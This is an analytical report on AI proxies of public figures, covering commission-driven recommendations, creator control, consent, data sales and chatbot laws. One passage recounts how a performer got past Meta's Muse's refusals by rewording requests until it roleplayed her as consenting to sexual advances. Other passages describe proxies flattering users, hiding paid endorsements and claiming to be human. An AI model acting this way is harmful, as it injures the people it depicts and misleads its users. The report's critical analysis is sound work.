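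The fan can't tell which of these answers she got. All of them would come in the creator's usual voice, and every sentence in them could be true, since a recommendation can mislead by what it leaves out. The fan also sees only her own answer. Suppose 10,000 fans ask the question, and an unbiased proxy would recommend the watch to 40% of them, because some do want sleep tracking. If a line in the proxy's instructions raises that to 50%, another 1,000 fans are steered to the watch, which is worth up to $35,000 in commission. An outsider would have to know the unbiased figure and ask about 190 times to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, while the operator could check its own records.

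A creator's proxy may recommend a sponsor's watch even if nobody scripts the recommendation. Her archive probably contains more posts about the watch than about the strap, because the watchmaker paid her to write them. The system searches for the posts closest to the fan's question, and the model may turn a paid endorsement into "I love this watch". The creator labelled the original post as an advertisement, but the model can easily drop the label when it rewrites the post, and the fan then mistakes a paid opinion for a personal one.

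On most questions, such as how to warm up, the same answer would suit all four parties. That makes the exceptions harder to spot, because a fan who has had many good answers has reason to trust the next one. Stating the size of the commission beside the recommendation might help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants resisted a chatbot better once they had read its instructions, though they were discussing politics rather than deciding what to buy.

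### How much the public figure controls

The creator's reputation protects the fan only if the creator can correct the proxy's answers. At best, she can choose what goes into the archive, ban topics, write preset answers and read the conversations. She could remove the paid posts, for example, or write one honest answer for all questions about monitors. Delphi and Coachvox offer some of these settings. But Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than three hours, and a proxy is supposed to save her that kind of work. In practice, she can correct only the mistakes she happens to hear about.

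A public figure can edit her proxy only within limits that the operator sets and can change. In *Illusions of Control*, Binker Cosen (2026) argues that control over a digital replica gradually passes from the person to the platform that hosts it. She is not opposed to replicas. She built one of herself in days on a tight budget and had it step in during her talk at a 2025 Columbia Law School symposium. But she is concerned that the platform decides on the design, the safeguards, the price and whether people can take their replica elsewhere, so the right to withdraw consent protects them less than it seems to. Meta's AI Studio supports her argument, since creators can no longer edit the characters that Meta keeps running.

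Other public figures can only turn their proxies on or off, as influencers on Weibo could. They can't remove one kind of mistake without losing all the good answers too. If a proxy sends 10,000 replies a month and one in a hundred is bad, the public figure has to accept 100 bad replies or give up 9,900 good ones. Most people would leave the proxy on, and would probably do the same if one in fifty were bad.

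#### No control: Vanniall and Muse

Some public figures have no control over their AI proxies. Vanniall, an adult performer based in New York, had heard from fans that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots. *'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026) describes how Vanniall tried this herself with Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, by posing as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention.

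She chose that setting to see how Muse would respond to a fan who behaved like one she had met at a real convention. That fan, drunk and apparently friendly, had taken hold of her and tried to pull her towards the bathrooms. He let go only when she asked him not to make her call security. Afterwards she turned away and cried.

At first, Muse agreed to act out a friendly meeting but refused to play a Vanniall who never said no, especially to anything sexual. Vanniall then suggested that it research her professional work and let the character consent on that basis. Muse refused again: "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." The man at the convention had failed to make that distinction. But with light prompting Vanniall got past the refusals, and Muse played a version of her that accepted and escalated every advance, including in a scene at a convention. Cole adds in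 *'Way more terrifying than I expected'* (2026) that she tried the same experiment and also found the results disturbing.

When the user began by asking what Vanniall was like, Muse summarised an interview in which Vanniall had complained that Meta let Muse talk about sex with adults while restricting performers like her. The complaint made no difference to the role Muse later played.

Two people deliberately testing the software can't show how often ordinary fans get this far, and there is no sign that the man at the convention had rehearsed with a chatbot. But a fan who wants to practise with a performer's proxy is motivated to keep rewording his requests. If he gets the proxy to comply, he practises with software that never objects before he meets the performer, who may. This risk falls mainly on the performer, who receives no income from the proxy and can't change its settings.

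Vanniall also has nothing to take down, because Muse made up its version of her in a private conversation at a user's request and could do so again for another user. By contrast, Meta could delete the unauthorised Taylor Swift chatbots once reporters had found them, because each had a profile.

### Advice from an expert's copy

People who ask a psychologist's or coach's proxy for advice are relying on the expert's judgement, so it matters whether the expert agreed to the proxy. The best-known early examples began without permission. Politico's *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People* (2023) reports that Martin Seligman, then 81, learned from an email that a former graduate student, Yukun Zhao, had built a "virtual Seligman". Zhao's team in China had trained it on 15 of Seligman's books. Seligman shared it with friends and family to see whether it gave advice as well as he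 did, and his wife was "blown away". He accepted it, but he refused other companies' later offers to license his work because he didn't know or trust them.

Alex Furmansky, an entrepreneur in California, built a chatbot from Esther Perel's podcasts to help himself through a break-up. A friend forwarded Perel his blog post about it. *Politico* counts her among those who decided to accept their copies, but her representative told the magazine that she had not "endorsed, encouraged, enabled Furmansky" or given up her right to sue. Someone who leaves a copy alone may have decided that a fight isn't worth the trouble, and the copy's users can't tell that from approval.

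The experts who use Delphi and similar tools chose to make AI copies of themselves. According to The Straits Times, the executive coach Alisa Cohn sends people who can't afford her fee to her AI double, as she used to send them to her podcast and book. Greg Buzek, who runs an advisory firm for the retail industry, sells access to his AI double for $30 a month. Rachitsky liked Lennybot so much that he became an adviser to Delphi. He may be right about its quality, but anyone who hears him recommend it should know that he advises the company.

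Dara Ladjevardian of Delphi compares a proxy to a book, as another artefact of someone's mind. The comparison fits the archive behind a proxy but not the answers it generates. An author reads every sentence of a book before it goes on sale, and reviewers and readers all see the same text. A reader who finds a mistake can write to the author, who can correct the next edition. Only the client reads the answer a proxy gives, and the client is the person least able to judge it.

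Suppose a therapist's proxy tells a woman to confront a violent husband, and he hurts her. The therapist can point out that she never wrote the advice. The operator supplied a tool and may never have read the conversation, and the language model's developer did not know anyone was using it to play a therapist. If responsibility follows control, all three are partly responsible. The therapist chose to offer marriage advice under her own name. The operator could have stopped the proxy from discussing violence or had it refer the woman to a helpline, and the developer decided how readily its model would answer such questions. If someone else had made the proxy, as happened to Perel, the therapist would not be responsible, though she would probably suffer most of the reputational damage.

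In person, the therapist would also have noticed that the woman was frightened, and could have asked her about it the following week. A therapist who wants to be answerable for her proxy would need something similar, such as an alert whenever a conversation turns to violence or self-harm, and time to follow up. She couldn't do this for thousands of clients, which is a good reason to limit a therapist's proxy to general education about relationships.

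Coaches and self-help authors have a stronger financial reason to go further than that. Gizmodo's *Self Help Ghouls Are Charging People Absurd Prices to Talk to Impersonator Chatbots* reports that the spiritual teacher David Ghiyam charges $15,000 an hour for private coaching and lets people talk to his AI version for as little as $1 a month. The dating coach Matthew Hussey told *The Wall Street Journal* about his own chatbot, "I literally can't do what it is doing." The chatbot can talk to more people than he can, but as *Gizmodo* objects, clients go to a coach for advice about their own situation.

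### What a politician's proxy can promise

The AI version of Mark Sewards answers his constituents, who are in a different position from fans. Some of them voted against him, but he represents them all and they may need his help. A proxy can do some of this work well. It can tell a constituent at two in the morning which form to fill in or which council department deals with damp.

A politician's proxy can't make a promise. Suppose a constituent asks an MP's proxy whether he will oppose a new road, and it answers that he will fight it all the way. If the MP said this in person, he would know he had made a promise, other people might have heard it, and breaking it could lose him votes. None of this is true of the proxy's answer, which is a prediction of what he would say based on his past speeches. If he has spoken about the road, the prediction may be a good one. If he hasn't, the general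 model supplies something plausible, and because such models tend to agree with users, it may well be whatever the constituent hopes to hear.

A neighbour who wants the road could then hear from the same proxy that the MP supports it. Politicians have long told different audiences different things, but they had to remember what they said and might be overheard. A proxy can do this in every conversation without anyone intending it. The MP gains goodwill from both neighbours, and if they compare notes, he can blame the software.

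An MP could give constituents some reason to trust his proxy by agreeing to stand by anything it says unless he corrects it within, say, a week, and by publishing the corrections. Few politicians would accept this, and constituents could judge from their reluctance how much weight to give the proxy's answers. A more modest rule would limit the proxy to positions he has already taken in public, with a link to each speech or vote, so its answers would be as reliable as that record.

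A campaign might also use a proxy to persuade voters or learn what worries them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot changed people's views on policy without using a familiar politician's name. Constituents who write to a proxy about their debts or landlords reveal their worries, which a party would like to know before an election. If a leader's proxy kept advising voters after the leader's death, as Modliński imagines, nobody would be left to keep its promises.

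### Who gets the conversations

A record that a fan takes beta blockers, sleeps badly and has just been left by her partner is useful to a watch company, and would be just as useful to a less scrupulous buyer. The operator usually has the only complete copy of such records, and if the operator is sold, the new owner may handle them differently.

Character.AI, where users had built characters that imitate real people, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including users' private chats. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company linked the chats to personal data such as IP addresses. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026)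 adds that the data also included risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. People had used the chatbots as friends, therapists and doctors, and had written about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that bankruptcy does not release a company from privacy law. They also said that Character.AI had told users it would not sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Under the terms proposed at the time, the buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that nothing would stop the buyer from selling the data again (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

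At first the public didn't know who the bidder was. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that someone registered a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition in Delaware on 13 November, and that Character.AI named it the opening bidder the next day, with an offer of $10 million. The judge approved the choice on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the company. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. At the states' urging, the court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

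Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. User information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but no under-18s' accounts or data will go to the buyer. The court had not yet approved the deal, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

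The exclusion of minors is a real concession, but it can cover only the accounts that Character.AI identifies as theirs, and it could easily miss a 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth. The statement's promise that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards also protects users less than a term in the contract would. The winning bid comes to about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million remaining American accounts, so the buyer doesn't need to do much with an account to get its money back.

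The company does have a point about continuity, though. A person who depends on a companion would suffer if the buyer received an empty platform, as Replika's users suffered when their chatbots changed. But someone who told a chatbot about an affair three years ago and never went back would much prefer that the company delete everything. The company could satisfy both by asking each user before moving their chats and deleting the chats of anyone who didn't reply. This would make the platform less valuable, since most former users would probably ignore the message, and the creditors would receive less money.

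The real people the characters imitate have even less say. In practice, a fan's conversation with a copy of a singer belongs to whoever owns the platform, so the singer can't promise the fan that it will stay private. An authorised proxy isn't necessarily safer. Zhao built the virtual Seligman because people in China found it very hard to get confidential help from a therapist, but *Politico* points out that the authorities could gain access to what users told it. Even if Seligman completely trusted Zhao, his former student, he might be unable to protect those users.

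### Danaher and Nyholm's conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have tried to say when a copy like this is acceptable. They call it a digital duplicate, a term that also covers copies of private individuals. Their "minimally viable permissibility principle" allows people to create and use a duplicate if five conditions hold. The person copied must give informed consent to its creation and continued use. The duplicate must do at least some good. People who interact with it must know what it is, and somebody must take appropriate steps to limit the harm. Finally, the situation must not call for the real person's presence.

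They meant this as a minimum standard that people with different moral views could accept. Even so, Danaher writes on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate appropriately (*The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, 2024).

Some proxies are easy to judge by these conditions. Muse's proxy of Vanniall fails because she did not consent, and no benefit to her fans can make up for that. The virtual Seligman failed at first and passed once Seligman consented, though he might have found it harder to refuse a finished product from a friend than a request beforehand. Marjorie agreed to CarynAI, but Forever Voices no longer had her consent when it kept its version running without her.

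The fitness creator's proxy is harder to assess. The creator has agreed to it, it answers useful questions, and it carries an AI label. Whether it meets the transparency condition depends on how much the fan has to know. If she only has to know that she is talking to software, the proxy meets the condition even while it steers her to the more expensive watch. It would be better to read the condition as covering the commission too, since the fan needs to know about it to judge the advice.

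The condition on harm leaves open who is responsible for meeting it. The creator's reputation is at stake, but the creator seldom sees the conversations, while the operator sees them but may profit from the harm. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* argues that the ethical conditions must be backed by enforceable legal rights and sound data-handling systems. That seems right for public figures' proxies, because the party that can most easily prevent harm has little reason to do so.

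*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies the principle outside entertainment, using it to assess duplicates in Holocaust testimony as a model for other fields. Testimony is a difficult case because much of its force comes from the fact that the witness was there, and a duplicate that composes new answers was not. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea, Nyholm and 20 colleagues are careful to write that duplicates can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology and values. The fitness creator's proxy reproduces the signs of her enthusiasm for the watch whether or not she feels any.

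Pope Leo XIV refused a proxy for reasons close to the condition about presence. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025) describes a July 2025 interview in which he told the journalist Elise Allen that someone had asked him to authorise an "artificial me". It would give a personal audience to anyone who signed on to a website and answer their questions. He said no. "If there's anybody who should not be represented by an avatar," he said, the pope was "high on the list". He feared that it would create a fake world in which people wonder what is true, and said that human life makes sense because people meet and form relationships, in which they can also discover God.

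Catholics give a pope's answers more authority than a fitness creator's, so a wrong one does more damage. A private audience with the pope is also valuable mainly because he is there, whereas a website could answer questions about church teaching perfectly well without pretending to be him. The importance of the person's presence also varies for other public figures. It adds little when a fan wants to know which workout to do on Tuesday, but a fan who wants to hear that a singer is proud of her can only hear it from the singer.

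### Scarce attention

Danaher and Nyholm raise a further worry, which they call the scarcity problem. A singer who answers ten fans a day gives them something rare, and they value it partly for that reason. If copies can do much of what a person does, the person becomes less scarce, and things often lose value as they become less scarce. Duplicates might therefore make people themselves less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm present this as an apparent threat that further argument may answer.

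Danaher and Nyholm distinguish instrumental scarcity, the limited supply of what a person can do for others, from intrinsic scarcity, which comes from being a unique individual. They argue that duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent, with good or bad results depending on the case, but don't reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it. They also take seriously the opposite view, that scarcity is a tragedy, because a person who can help only a few people leaves the rest without help.

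*There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) argues that the thesis has no support, although it would be one of the most important insights in the ethics of technology if it were true. Other critics focused on relational scarcity, which concerns the value of a person's relationships as well as their contributions to the world. Nyholm replied to both in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024). Lange extended the idea to groups, using "collective scarcity" for the limits they face in maintaining their size, cohesion and function. For instance, members of a singer's fan club need one another partly because none of them can talk to her, and they may have less reason to meet if each has a private copy of her.

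The evidence from fans mostly supports the distinction between the two kinds of scarcity. AI replies on Weibo had less effect where there were many of them, which suggests that replies lose value as they become common. Marjorie's fans went on paying for messages from her, the ATEEZ fans wanted to talk to the real members, and Ghiyam can still ask $15,000 an hour. The existence of a copy doesn't seem to have made any of these people less valuable. But a message may lose value when fans can't tell whether the person wrote it. Once a singer has a proxy that writes in her style, fans may assume that a note she wrote herself came from the software, and she loses an easy way to show them that she cares.

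### The case for access

The best argument for proxies is that the scarcity of access to public figures is a tragedy. Cohn's fee shuts out most of the people who would like her help, and before she had an AI double, they had only a podcast that couldn't answer them. Harvard Business School lets students practise their pitches on avatars of its professors before they face an investor. Seligman is pleased that his ideas could be useful after his death, which he called "as close to immortality as a scientist can come". Proxies also relieve public figures of more messages than anyone could answer, and give some performers distance from abuse. Most fans could never realistically have talked to the person, so the proxy takes nothing away from them.

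But fans have another alternative, a general chatbot that costs little or nothing and has most of the same knowledge as the proxy's model. A proxy has to offer something more to justify its price, and some do by searching an archive of good material that the general model wasn't trained on or reproduces poorly. Buzek's clients, for instance, pay to ask about research that he otherwise sells to companies. Where the archive is thin, or the questions go beyond it, the proxy mainly adds the person's name and manner, which make the fan trust the answer more without making it any better.

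BuddyPro, a start-up that builds AI doubles, advertises to experts with the line "If AI replaces expert advice, make sure it's YOUR AI doing the replacing." This makes sense for the expert, who would otherwise lose clients to a general chatbot, but it gives the client no reason to prefer the expert's version. To compare them, she would need to see both answer the same question, with their sources and any commissions disclosed. A general chatbot may have commercial interests of its own, so the comparison could go either way. The fan choosing between the strap and the watch could already ask a general chatbot the same question, but because she trusts the creator, she may not think to check.

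## Laws and design limits that apply to proxies

A fan who trusts a creator has little reason to double-check the answers of the creator's proxy, so she depends on the operator's restraint and the law for protection. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules that apply to proxies for other things, such as chatbots in general, advertising or stolen likenesses, so whether a rule covers a particular proxy depends on its definitions. Three products differ enough to test those definitions: an agent that posts labelled replies to an influencer's followers, as on Weibo; a business expert's proxy that clients pay for by the month; and a romantic digital twin of an adult performer, like those on OhChat.

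### Deception

The European Union has the broadest rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus regulation delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, but not this rule, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Ropes & Gray found only one extension under Article 50, which gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

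In the EU, Article 50 would apply to all three products because they talk to people directly. The tag on Weibo's replies would probably satisfy it, and Lennybot's name might make a label unnecessary. Under the same article, anyone who uses an AI system to produce pictures, audio or video that could pass for a real person must disclose that the material is artificial. A voice note from the romantic twin in the performer's cloned voice therefore needs its own disclosure, but a text message in her style does not.

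Article 50 addresses only the false belief that a human is writing, so a singer's proxy could comply with it and still claim that the singer had read a fan's message. A proxy that was labeled as AI but insisted it was human, as Big sis Billie did, would presumably break the rule, because users would no longer know that they were talking to an AI.

The main American rules on sponsored recommendations are the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser must honestly hold the opinion, and the audience must be told about any payment it would not expect. The 2023 revision also covers endorsers who only appear to be people, such as virtual influencers.

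Whether the Guides apply depends on the message, not the type of product, so they could cover all three. If the fitness creator's proxy tells a fan "I love this watch", the fan will take it as the creator's opinion, so the commission needs to be disclosed next to that statement. An expert's proxy that recommends the expert's own book is different because clients already know the expert profits. A romantic twin that offers a paid photo is selling its own content rather than endorsing someone else's product, so the Guides don't help the buyer.

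The endorsement rules are also hard to apply to generated answers. The Commission can read a sponsored post, but each fan sees a different recommendation in a private chat. The creator could plausibly argue that she neither knew nor should have known what her proxy told one fan, though that defence is weaker if she never checks its conversations.

### Dependence

The rules on dependence have narrower definitions, and the three products fare differently under them.

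| Law | Reply agent | Expert's proxy | Romantic twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Probably outside: no lasting relationship | Probably inside if it remembers clients | Inside |
| New York, AI companion law | Outside: no memory or personal dialogue | Usually outside, unless it asks about feelings unprompted | Inside if it has all three features in the definition |
| China, human-like AI measures | Probably outside: the interaction is not continuous | Outside for business questions, possibly inside for coaching | Inside |

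California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The word "capable" makes the definition broad. Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026) that an operator need not have designed the system for companionship, as long as it can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user prompts it. A business expert's proxy could do both for a client who started writing to it about her divorce.

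The operator of an expert's proxy might rely on an exclusion for bots used "only" for customer service, productivity and similar purposes, but that would be difficult if clients can talk to the proxy about anything. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that compliance may depend on subjective judgements about what counts as a sustained relationship. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring argued that the bill's definition might even cover chatbots on company websites.

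SB 243 gives an adult fan of a covered proxy fairly few protections. The operator must tell her that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must have a protocol for referring her to a crisis service if she mentions suicide. If a violation injures her, she can sue for her losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not limit how long the operator may keep her talking or how much it may charge.

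New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) requires that a system do all three of the following to be covered. It must remember the user in order to personalise the interaction, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law would not cover Lennybot if it only answered questions about products, but it could cover an executive coach's proxy that opened by asking how a client felt about his new boss. The operator of a romantic twin could try to avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions, though this would presumably make the twin harder to sell.

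New York's law requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do so at the start of an interaction (this opening notice is required at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The operator must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

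China regulates emotional attachment to AI through interim measures that took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI systems that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating in "continuous emotional interactions" with users, according to *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). The description of imitation fits a proxy almost perfectly, so coverage depends on whether its interactions with users are continuous and emotional. The December 2025 draft, quoted in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026), referred to emotional interaction without requiring it to be continuous. Weibo's agent, which learns each influencer's style, was more likely to fall under the draft than it is under the final text, because one friendly reply, such as one about carrot juice, is hardly a continuous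 emotional interaction.

Latham & Watkins list anti-addiction duties among the final requirements of China's rules. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* says the draft required operators to detect emotional distress or dependency and intervene, with a human taking over in cases of suicide or self-harm. The draft also banned services that simulate family relationships for elderly users. The article predicts that operators will find such provisions extremely hard to implement. For instance, software that measured only time would often intervene with fans who were heavy users but not dependent.

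Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final measures for leaving key concepts and the position of the regulated parties unclear. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That would help with proxies, where the operator, the model's developer and the public figure can each claim that another is responsible.

#### Adam's Law

California's next law is much stricter, but only for children. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably engage in harmful conduct. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he feared it would effectively ban children from using chatbots. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

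The text published by CalMatters (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Under it, an operator must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. An operator that admits under-18s must by default limit them to an hour per session and two hours a day, turn off notifications, and stop the chatbot from using earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, flattering the child excessively, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

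Suppose the fan who asked a singer's proxy about nursing college is 17. The proxy's "I'm so proud of you" would come close to a claim of emotion, and its "I read this twice" suggests a human reader. No specific ban covers the advice to give up her place, but the operator would have to consider foreseeable financial harm in its risk assessment. The law also restricts advertisements during a chat, but it exempts recommendations the child explicitly asks for. That exemption would apply if a 17-year-old asked the fitness creator's proxy which heart-rate monitor to buy. A separate clause requires labels on all advertising to children, so the operator would still be unwise to hide the commission.

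Under Adam's Law, an operator that limits its romantic proxies to adults needs only to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are also exempt from independent safety audits until 2032. Meta would need an audit, but a start-up running a few hundred creators' proxies almost certainly would not before then.

### Likeness

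Another group of laws protects the person copied. The Beijing Internet Court decided an early case about a bookkeeping app that let users create AI companions, choose their names and pictures, and decide whether each was a friend, a lover or a relative. Many users chose the same well-known public figure without his consent. The company argued that its users had made the companions, but the court found that the company had designed and organised the service and had therefore infringed his rights over his name and image and his general personality rights. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision as a model case in 2022.

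The ruling would help a performer in Vanniall's position more than a rule against individual fake profiles would, because it holds a company responsible for a tool that invites users to make copies. It did not help the app's users, who lost companions they had spent time shaping. The court had no reason to consider the users, because they had partly caused the infringement.

China's internet regulator took a similar approach in draft rules on digital virtual humans, published in April 2026. According to MLex's *China proposes rules for digital virtual-human services* (2026), providers would have to protect the personality rights of real people whose sensitive data they use for modelling. The consultation closed on 6 May. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus bans "nudifier" apps from December 2026. According to Cooley, the ban covers systems that generate realistic depictions of an identifiable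 person's intimate parts, so it matters most for a sexual digital twin that the performer never approved.

Since January 2025, California and New York have made a contract clause allowing a digital replica of someone unenforceable if the replica does work the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had no lawyer or union to represent them. This could help a young creator who signs away her voice in a single vague sentence. But a proxy mostly does work that nobody could do in person. CarynAI talked to several fans at once, day and night, so its operator could argue that most of those hours replaced no work Marjorie would otherwise have done in person.

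The NO FAKES Act, a bill that US senators reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control realistic replicas of their voice and appearance. It would not cover a text-only proxy that copied a singer's opinions and turns of phrase.

All of these laws help fans indirectly, because a proxy that the public figure can veto is less likely to misrepresent her. Fans could also learn from a specific contract exactly what she had agreed to, but none of these laws requires the parties to publish it. When a public figure uses her rights to shut a proxy down, fans who depend on it lose it without warning.

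### Evidence for design limits

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed many ways of designing safer proxies. Only some have been through experiments, and usually on ordinary chatbots.

| Limit | Evidence | Effect on the operator's income |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated AI labels | Experiments on single labels and constant banners found little effect on influence; periodic reminders remain untested | Probably a small loss |
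| No claims of feeling or presence | Kirk and colleagues tested warmth as a whole, not these claims alone | Some loss, because warm chatbots are more engaging at first |
| Fewer, selective replies | Observational evidence from Weibo | Lower running costs, fewer extra comments |
| Refusal of certain topics | Mixed results from trials that assigned topics | Loss of the most intimate conversations |
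| Time caps | Untested; researchers have tested going without AI altogether | Loss under per-minute billing, saving under a flat subscription |
| Spending caps | Untested | Loss from the heaviest spenders |
| Hand-over to a human in a crisis | Untested on proxies | Cost of trained staff |
| Notice before shutdown | One experiment with short conversations | Very small cost |
| Deletion of chats | Untested as a protection for fans | Lower value if the company is sold |

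The law has relied most on repeated labels, which have some of the weakest evidence behind them. Neither New York nor California requires proxies to tell fans that the singer never sees their messages, which would be more informative.

Limits on what a proxy says about itself look more promising, since warm chatbots produced signs of dependency in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But the researchers varied warmth as a whole, so the trial can't show whether removing only a proxy's claims of feeling, such as "I miss you," would help. Memory made little difference in the trial, which suggests that California's decision to switch memory off for children may achieve less than its limits on flattery and romance. However, the trial lasted four weeks and included only adults.

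The evidence for limiting topics is mixed. Emotional topics increased signs of dependency in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but personal topics slightly reduced dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The case for limits is clearer where a wrong answer could injure someone. For example, a fitness proxy that refused questions about medicines could not tell a fan to skip her heart tablet. Such a limit needs a separate filter, because Muse stopped refusing when Vanniall and a reporter kept rewording their requests.

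California's two-hour daily cap is much longer than the doses researchers have studied. Some of Kirk and colleagues' participants showed signs of dependency after talking for five to ten minutes each weekday, and the cap would allow at least twelve times as much. It also applies separately to each operator, so a child who reached the limit on one company's proxy could switch to another's. The limit would at least be firm, unlike CarynAI's wind-down after about an hour.

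A time cap reduces income for operators who charge by the minute but saves running costs for those who sell subscriptions, so the strongest resistance will probably come from the per-minute operators. A time cap also does little to limit what their customers spend, since two hours a day at CarynAI's price would still cost thousands of dollars a month. A dollar limit that the fan sets before the conversation starts addresses the debt directly.

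Selective replies are harder to judge. Limiting replies protects the value of the singer's attention better than it protects fans. AI replies on Weibo had more effect when there were fewer of them. A limit would reduce the number of people affected, but it could make each reply feel more like a sign that the singer had noticed, and fans might write more in the hope of getting one.

American laws mostly don't require operators to hand the conversation to a human when a fan writes about suicide, though doing so has obvious appeal. SB 243 and New York's law require a referral to a crisis service, while Adam's Law requires operators to notify a linked parent or give a child direct access to a crisis line when the danger is imminent. If a member of staff does take over, the operator has to announce it, because someone who continues in the singer's name without telling the fan is a paid chatter,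 even if they mean well.

Giving fans advance notice of a shutdown takes little effort, and Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that it softens the loss. SB 243, Adam's Law and New York's companion law do not require it. But an operator may be unable to give notice, as when CarynAI stopped shortly after police arrested the head of Forever Voices. A requirement to let fans export their conversations at any time would still help those who had done so before the shutdown.

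Deleting chats protects fans against a sale like Character.AI's, but it can destroy evidence. Adam's Law bars operators from selling children's personal information but requires them to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm. A family trying to learn what a proxy told their son would need those records. Complaints about Chai's 14-day limit suggest that some users also want to keep their history. Deletion at the fan's request seems better than automatic deletion, with an exception for records of serious harm.

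### Enforcement

The largest recent cases have relied on older laws. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The states filed separately but coordinated their suits, which share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They accuse the company of breaking state consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). ChatGPT is a general chatbot, not a proxy, and the courts have not yet decided the claims.

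Character.AI is a closer case because its characters included celebrities. Several states began investigating it after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024. They identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October 2026, forty attorneys general argued in the company's bankruptcy case that its restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

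Consumer protection law can help fans whether or not a proxy meets the definition of a companion. A deceptive reply under a post can violate it as easily as deception by a proxy acting as a romantic partner. But regulators usually act after the harm, and the fan has to discover the deception first. Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that in Europe, the AI Act's supervisory and enforcement provisions began to operate only in August 2026, on the same day as Article 50.

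### Free expression and adult choice

The companion laws face a legal challenge as well as a practical one. According to Nelson Mullins, an executive order directed the US Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on grounds of free speech and interstate commerce. A rule that stops a chatbot from expressing romantic interest restricts the content of a conversation, even though an author may write a love letter in a celebrity's voice. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed a separate California law on social media for under-16s over a similar concern, arguing that its broad definition of addictive features would cut young people off from essential information.

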